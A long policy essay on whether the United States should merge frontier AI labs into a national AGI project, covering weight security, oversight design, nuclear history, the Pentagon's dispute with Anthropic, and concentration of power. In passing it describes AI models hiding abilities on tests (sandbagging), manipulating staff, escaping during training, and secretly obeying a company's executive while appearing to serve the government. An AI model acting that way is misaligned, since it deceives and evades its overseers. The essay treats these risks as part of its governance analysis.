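*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights could have run the model for less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), but could perhaps work it out from the weights. The developer could not get the weights back or see what the thief did with them.

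A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because anyone who can ask a model questions can collect its answers. A national project could prevent it by refusing to sell access, but then the public could not use the models either.

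Research methods are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep the weights in one place, but another RAND report notes that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. After a merger, a spy who would now learn one lab's methods might learn those of all five. Managers could reduce this risk by restricting what each researcher sees, but that would slow the research.

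### RAND's five security levels

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to seizing the building with soldiers. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and basic security training |
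| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Approval from several people for sensitive access, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Critical protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
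| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone with access, and eight independent layers |

The top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. A model close to superintelligence would probably attract such an attack.

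RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. A company can check its employees' backgrounds, but it can't issue government security clearances or collect secret intelligence on who plans to attack it. It also has little commercial reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits the rest of the country. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government share classified intelligence with the labs and help pay for security that no company could justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from the recommendations.

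State help does not guarantee security. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What Gladstone AI found

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, makes some of the most alarming claims about lab security. Over a 12-month investigation, they inspected data centers with former special forces operators and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments.

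The Harrises concluded that the Chinese government had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders neglected security because they expected a mild punishment at most and feared that stricter security would make them lose the race to AGI. If so, a merger would reduce the problem by removing domestic rivals, but a law that held every lab to the same security standard would also reduce it.

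Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the Harrises kept many of their sources anonymous and blacked out parts of the text. They do cite some public cases. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. These cases show that China can get secrets out of large American technology companies, though neither involved the weights of a frontier model.

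A national project would inherit many of the private labs' weaknesses. American data centers depend on Chinese components, some of which China could use for spying or sabotage, and making them elsewhere would take years. The Harrises also regard the large number of Chinese researchers in American labs as a risk, because China's government uses family and financial ties to recruit informants. A merged project would either employ the same people or lose much of its talent. The Harrises say the government could act on some of their recommendations immediately, without a full national project.

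### One target or several

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson compare how exposed a single merged project and separate labs would be to spies. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. But it might have as many buildings and employees as the separate labs, and a spy could try to bribe any of those employees. If the project grew larger than all the labs it replaced combined, it could be easier to break into. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defenses were ready.

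Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five labs has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 41%. A merged project with a 10% risk would be much safer, but if spies concentrated on it and raised its risk to 41%, the merger would not reduce the risk of theft. The government could also leave the labs separate and protect them well enough to cut each one's risk to 2%. The chance of at least one theft would then be about 10%, the same as for the merged project before spies stepped up their attacks.

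Hadshar and Davidson think that a merged project's weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. A merger might therefore do more to keep weights away from terrorists and small states than from China. That would help, because terrorists might use a stolen model to make weapons, but it would do little to protect the American lead over China.

### Lab security in December 2026

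Two people told the Financial Times for a December 4 story that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in August Anthropic itself had called its security inadequate for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. It treated state attacks that use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

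Some of the labs' security staff are already working with government specialists on SL5, the top security level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in sealed enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the enclave's only link to the outside carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who got past every other defense would need about 230 days to copy them.

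The draft also sets out five levels of staff vetting, which Thiergart and colleagues call the best approximation of government clearances that companies could manage. They are not sure this vetting is good enough, and suggest that if it isn't, labs might need classified contracts, information from the government, or new legal powers. None of these requires a merger. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to develop SL5 protection for both government and industry. Security is therefore a strong reason for the government to help the labs, but a weak reason to combine them.

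### Who should make the hard choices

Better security would give developers more time, but somebody would still have to decide how to use it. Aschenbrenner gives the example of deciding whether to delay training when news of a Chinese theft complicates the choice. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that the labs have not shown the competence or seriousness such decisions demand, and that no chief executive should have the final say over them, any more than over nuclear weapons.

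A president would have some practical advantages over a company executive. He or she could see the secret intelligence about the theft, ask allies for help, and negotiate with China. Courts and voters could also hold a president to account.

This is a good argument about who has the right to decide, but it does not show that they would decide carefully. A president could lawfully order the training run to continue, perhaps because an election was near or because advisers exaggerated the Chinese threat. Voters might not learn about the warning signs for years.

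The government would also need people who understood the test results. A merged project could hire the labs' own researchers to build AI, but it would need different experts to check their work. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the Pentagon's inspector general or Congress's auditors have the technical knowledge to do this. Even AI specialists may lack the right background. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research have suitable people, but if the project hired them all as developers, nobody outside would be left to check it.

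### The Atomic Energy Commission

Hiring experts would not be enough if their employer had a reason to ignore them. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project, had some of the best nuclear scientists in the world. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and made the AEC responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety.

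The conflict between these jobs became obvious in a dispute over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the core. The AEC issued interim safety rules in 1971, but experts from its own laboratories questioned them at public hearings the next year. Critics accused the agency of being too committed to nuclear power to judge its dangers fairly. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC's research and weapons programs went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

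The 1974 reform suggests that a national AGI project should separate the developer from the regulator, but it mainly helped with civilian power plants, where the NRC could regulate private companies. The government's nuclear weapons plants remained largely outside the NRC's authority, and the agencies that ran them mostly supervised themselves. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch over these plants. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Department of Energy must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

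A national AGI project would be more like nuclear weapons plants than nuclear power stations, because the government would be the developer and would consider the work vital to defense. Even an independent regulator might have little power over the project unless Congress gave it more authority than it gave the board that oversees the weapons plants.

### A design for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design would do this. It is based partly on interviews with AI safety and governance experts, and it takes no position on whether the United States should have a national project. The introduction promises four priorities, but the text describes only three:

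- Find out how hard it is to align AI, meaning to make it behave as its developers intend. If attempts to stop models from deceiving people keep failing, for instance, the project should conclude that the problem is hard.
- Keep the option of giving up the race. The project should be able to stop if it finds that it can't build AGI safely.
- Decide early what to do with AGI. A plan to use it against rivals' weapons, for instance, could start a war.

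The design then has seven safety features:

- Reporting. Technical teams report their models' abilities at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
- Pauses. Both junior staff and the president can stop a training run.
- A board. Technical experts decide whether the riskiest work may go ahead.
- Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the project's precautions work, and a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
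- A geopolitics division. Analysts track China's progress and plan for crises. They work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster.
- A verification project. Engineers at a national laboratory develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty on AI.
- A plan for automated research. The board limits how far AI systems may speed up the project's work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

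The pause rules are based on Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped by going to one senior colleague, the point of contact. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy could use these rules to sabotage the project, but thinks requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

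The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, including before and after the first stage of training, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The NRC similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

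The board would judge these safety cases, and Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not members and the committee did not have to take their advice. The AGI board's experts would be full members and would have the same access to data centers and staff as the contractors who work there. They would rule only on technical safety and leave decisions about military strategy to others. Routine matters would need a simple majority, while using a new model or resuming a paused run would need a supermajority.

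Staff who thought their managers were ignoring a danger could use a dissent channel. It would have to resolve their complaints, whereas many such channels only make sure that leaders hear them. As in a process at the NRC, three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review the technical disagreement. The employee could stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and could appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an AI disaster that has never happened. A new law could protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

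### One warning sign, step by step

Suppose an engineer notices during a training run that the model does worse on hacking tests whenever it seems to recognize that they are tests. It may be hiding its abilities, or the tests may be faulty. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, this is roughly what would happen:

1. The engineer asks the point of contact to stop the run, and the point of contact does so immediately.
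2. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written explanation to the compliance and risk monitoring teams.
3. If those teams find the warning credible, they alert the board and a senior official in the executive branch within a few more hours.
4. The developers write a safety case for resuming the run, while the risk monitoring team estimates how likely each possible disaster is.
5. The board votes. If it had five members and needed four votes to resume, any two members could keep the run stopped.
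6. If the danger is real and the pause looks likely to be long, the United States tells China that it has stopped, offers evidence of the problem if it can, and tries to start treaty talks.

If a manager rejected the warning at the second step and restarted the run, the engineer could take the case to the dissent panel.

In Aschenbrenner's example, these rules would keep the run stopped while the evidence was ambiguous, because the developers have to show that it is safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and accepts that the rules would delay AGI until somebody could. But the news that China had stolen the weights would put the board under great pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk its members tolerate, even if they are supposed to consider only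 technical safety.

### What would make leaders obey

Merging the labs would make the pause rules easier to keep in one respect, because no American lab could overtake the project by being less careful. But an approval body for separate labs could enforce the same rules, and officials might find it easier to stop a company than to stop a project that the president had promised would beat China.

A president who disliked the board's decisions could try to replace its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC, one of the agencies Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model for the board. Rules on appointments would help a little. For example, the Senate must confirm each member of the board for nuclear weapons plants, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. Project leaders could also avoid a board vote by dividing a large training run into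 pieces too small to need approval.

Congress could make the rules harder to break by refusing to fund any large training run that the board had not approved. Hastings-Woodhouse describes enforcing a treaty with chips that need a license to operate, and the board could also use such chips to control the project. If the board's members held the licenses, an official who wanted to ignore the board would have to get their cooperation or defeat the hardware.

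The researchers could refuse to work on a run they considered unsafe. The threat of losing staff may have helped persuade OpenAI to pause in August 2026. After a merger, unhappy researchers would have no other American frontier lab to join, so the project's leaders would have less reason to worry about losing them.

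## What would military purposes and secrecy do to safety?

Congress would probably pay for a national AGI project as a defense program, since both 2024 proposals justify one by the rivalry with China. Critics think this purpose would make the project less safe. A president who wanted military advantage would judge the project's director by how much the project delivered. The director would then have a reason to drop safety measures that took time or made a model refuse orders.

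The argument that military purposes would weaken safety is strongest for measures that take time or restrict what officers can do with a model. It is weaker for reliability, because a general has as much reason as a researcher to fear a weapon that ignores orders. But a government that expects to lose a war may accept an unreliable weapon, and ordinary military tests might miss a fault that appears only when the stakes are high.

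### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears developed a broader version of this objection in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He used securitization theory, which studies how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. In this theory, somebody with authority presents a danger as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject, such as the Covid lockdowns.

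Sears argues that leaders who see a threat to their nation usually turn to weapons, deterrence and getting ahead of rivals, but that they have more reason to hold back together if they see a threat to all of humanity. He compared ten cases, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, and found that efforts to remove a shared danger tended to fail when the great powers put national security first. In the 1940s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to fear losing an arms race more than the arms race itself, and the Baruch Plan for atomic energy collapsed.

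In 2024 a critic of Aschenbrenner applied this theory to *Situational Awareness*, which mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The critic's best point is that the fear behind the project's funding would have to fade before its leaders could use their lead to work on safety. Hadshar and Davidson make a similar point about selling a merger as a way to beat China.

Sears's cases don't prove that talk of national security caused the failures. Nuclear weapons are far more useful in war than the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so governments would have found them harder to give up whatever their leaders said. The successes also didn't always last. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. But if superintelligence seemed likely to give a military advantage, it would resemble the nuclear cases more than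 the ozone case, which is a reason to doubt that a defense project would slow down.

### The Manhattan Project's record

The Manhattan Project kept going after its original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had disappeared. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, though the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far behind, but work at Los Alamos continued at full speed.

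Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat later wrote that many of the others stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan and others worried about their careers.

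Scientists who stayed also tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, recommended demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and make other countries distrust American promises. The four physicists who advised the government on the bomb's use replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

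In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first rejected publicly announced surrender terms. The petition went through Army channels, and General Groves held it until August. Truman almost certainly never saw it.

Secrecy made this dissent easy to ignore, because the scientists could not take their case to newspapers or to most members of Congress. They had more success once they could speak openly. In November 1945 some of them founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Their campaign helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian agency instead of the Army. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence over what they build, and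 so a moral responsibility for it. The history supports this, but the scientists had the most influence after the bombs had been dropped.

The history of the bomb offers less evidence about accidents. The dissenters objected to how the government would use a bomb that worked, and the war with Japan gave officials another reason to finish it. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues took the danger seriously and calculated that it was almost impossible. A military project can therefore pay attention to a danger that would kill its own side. But those physicists could do the calculation before they built anything, and AI researchers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence. An AI system might also escape during training, before any official had decided to use it.

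### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some writers think the comparison with nuclear weapons is part of the problem. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that the comparison is now everywhere in American debates about AI. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to what the comparison implies about command and control, safety, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

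She finds the comparison partly useful on the question of command, because in both cases a great deal depends on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear strike could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of the order, whereas a released model does its damage later, when people use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. There is also no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use.

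Gibbons's comparison also raises a problem for a national project, which might replace control by one chief executive with control by one president. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to order a first strike. Anyone who wants a president to control AGI has to explain why sole authority would be safer for AGI than for nuclear weapons.

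The historian Adam Tooze objects that comparing AI to the nuclear arms race makes AI seem more familiar than it is. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people turn to history when they are uncertain and often choose stories with reassuring endings. He finds the arms race comforting in this way because governments managed it. In a Financial Times column, he added that the bomb came from a government program run by scientists, soldiers and officials, while AI came from companies that sell advertising and search, and the people leading it are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest.

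Tooze also cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who did their best to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. If the government took over AGI development but worked through contracts with the AI companies, the companies would have the same motive to exaggerate the threat from China.

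Other writers find the nuclear comparison useful. For *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) read Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to find out why scientists kept working on something they knew was so dangerous. He found their reasons "eerily similar" to those AI developers give today, and concluded that somebody will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw the practical lesson that governing a technology at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks for it.

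### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill people without human control.

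In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

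On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would contradict the first threat by declaring the company essential to national security.

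Amodei refused on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close here".

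As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. The company therefore had to fight in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
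| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, which contradicted Michael's memo. By then the government had largely dropped the memo's claim and said it could not trust the company. Lin blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

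The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon more room. It had refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of "new red lines" in future, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. She was outvoted in September, when Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"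 and ruining military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The administration was divided. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). News outlets had reported in April that the National Security Agency and NASA were using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The Pentagon nevertheless planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October and was introducing frontier models adapted for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

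The appeals case was still open in November. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. If both existing rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its sensitive contracts but cannot stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

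### Could a lab refuse inside a national project?

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers, and it could sue because it was a separate company. A lab inside a national project might have neither advantage. If the government owned the lab, the director could replace managers who insisted on limits. If the lab remained private but could work only for the project, losing the contract would put it out of business. Its staff could also have less legal protection if they were government employees, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what government employees say as part of their official duties.

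Competition did not stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted, however. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI soon signed a contract. The technologist Phillip Torrone, quoted by Slashdot, thought the contract contained "the same red lines, just worded differently". If he is right, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier that argued about them in public. Having several competing labs makes it possible for one to refuse, but each refusal also matters less to the government because it can turn to another lab.

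Researchers who refused work as a group might have more power in a single project, because the government would have no other developer to turn to. During the dispute, 856 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies not to allow mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. A strike by a thousand researchers could badly delay a national project, but it could fail if AI systems were doing most of the research by then or if the government threatened to revoke strikers' security clearances.

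The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mainly about how the military could use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about loss of control. Both worried that Claude was unpredictable. Anthropic wanted to keep an unreliable system away from autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon feared that the system's restrictions would make it fail in battle. A national project under military command would probably settle such disagreements in the Pentagon's favor, and the public might never hear about them.

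### What classification would cost

A national project would probably classify much of its work. That could slow safety research, because researchers find mistakes by checking one another's results. Suppose the project discovered that a popular method for detecting deception in AI systems did not work. If it kept the result secret, universities and foreign developers would still rely on the method. Americans would suffer too if an AI system then escaped from a foreign lab.

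Secrecy can also keep the project's own staff ignorant of dangers. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the Manhattan Project the Army would not tell workers at Oak Ridge what they were making. They did not know that uranium mixed with water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry uranium, so they were storing it dangerously. Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers understood the physics, and the officer in charge agreed within minutes.

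Anthropic already cannot see what military users ask Claude to do. The government version records a risk score for each request, but the company cannot read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the model misbehaved on a classified system, its developers might not find out. A national project could correct this by giving the developers security clearances, but independent researchers would still see nothing.

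Outside testers could get clearances as well, but they would then depend on the government for access, which would give them a reason to soften their criticism of the project. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) reviews Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War experts who publicly advocated arms control while privately working for weapons-makers.

Whistleblowers would risk harsher penalties. An employee who breaks a company's confidentiality agreement may face a lawsuit, but one who gives classified information to a journalist may go to prison. Employees could lawfully report concerns to an inspector general, a congressional committee or an internal dissent channel, but they would have to hope that someone there acted.

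People cannot consent to risks that the government hides from them. After the first atomic test in July 1945, the Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded. Families living downwind received no warning about the fallout. An experiment with superintelligence could endanger far more people, and secrecy would prevent voters from deciding whether to take the risk.

### The case for secrecy

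Supporters of secrecy reply that some AI research is too dangerous to publish. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists got the measurement wrong and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this error delayed the Germans, but publishing the correct measurements would certainly have helped them. A method for making AI improve itself might also be worth keeping secret.

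Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. In 1945, Soviet intelligence knew more about the project than the American public and most of Congress did. If an AGI project had poor security, a rival government could likewise know more about it than the country's own public and most of its legislators.

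A sensible rule might be to classify methods that make AI more powerful and publish those that make it safer, although some methods do both. For example, a better way to make models follow instructions also makes them more useful. The project could at least publish its failures, safety test results and rules for stopping a training run without revealing how to build the model.

Private labs are already secretive, so classification would partly replace one kind of secrecy with another. Companies protect their methods as trade secrets, and until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Public pressure made OpenAI abandon that policy within days of its exposure. Officials can resist such pressure more easily when revealing the policy is a crime. Legislators can require private labs to publish safety information,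 as California has done, whereas the president could classify the same information in a national project.

Members of Congress can oversee classified programs and hear evidence that the public can't. How well they do this depends on how many of them know about a program and whether they can get expert help. The law lets the defense secretary restrict reports on the most sensitive military programs to the leaders of a few committees. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance program but could not discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate it. To judge a training run for superintelligence, members would need permission to bring their own cleared AI experts, and those experts would need enough access to test the project's claims.

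## Would it put too much power in one government's hands?

Whoever gives a superintelligence its orders could become more powerful than any ruler in history. That person might be the chief executive of a frontier lab if the industry stays as it is, but would probably be the president under a national project. The choice between the two arrangements depends on who could misuse superintelligence and who could stop them. Hadshar and Davidson's view of that risk is their main reason for leaning against merging the labs into one project, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks the risk is a good reason to merge them.

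### The case against chief executives

Aschenbrenner points out in Situational Awareness that the American military could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country. To guard against this, Americans rely on a single chain of command and the constitutional checks that restrain it, rather than letting private companies keep nuclear arsenals. He calls the government's superior force "an enormous civilizational achievement" because it lets people settle disputes in court instead of fighting. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever made, leaving it with the labs would give up that achievement.

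Some people would rather prevent any monopoly by publishing the model weights. Aschenbrenner replies that this would arm terrorists and hostile states. He also expects rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers, so he doesn't expect thousands of small ones to keep each other in check.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how an executive could gain such power. The top labs are now within a few months of each other, but a few months would matter much more once AI was speeding up AI research. If research went ten times faster than today, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. The police and the armed forces might then depend on that company's AI for protection, and nobody could protect them from the company itself. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the systems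 the government relied on would be serving the executive while appearing to serve the government. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to design weapons.

People on the left make a similar case. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that "oligarchs" should not control a weapon of mass destruction. A follow-up column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), explains that nationalization here means seizing the companies without bailing out their owners.

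Sam Altman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Musk had once wanted more control over OpenAI, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. The founders' objection applies equally to a president in charge of a national AGI project.

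### OpenAI's boardroom crisis

Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test almost certainly refers to OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to benefit humanity rather than investors. On November 17 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Fortune (2023) described the five days that followed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman, and the board soon replaced her. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned. The threat was believable because Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered them jobs. On November 21, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

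OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his removal. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but they acted in a hurry, without investigating fully or giving him a chance to respond.

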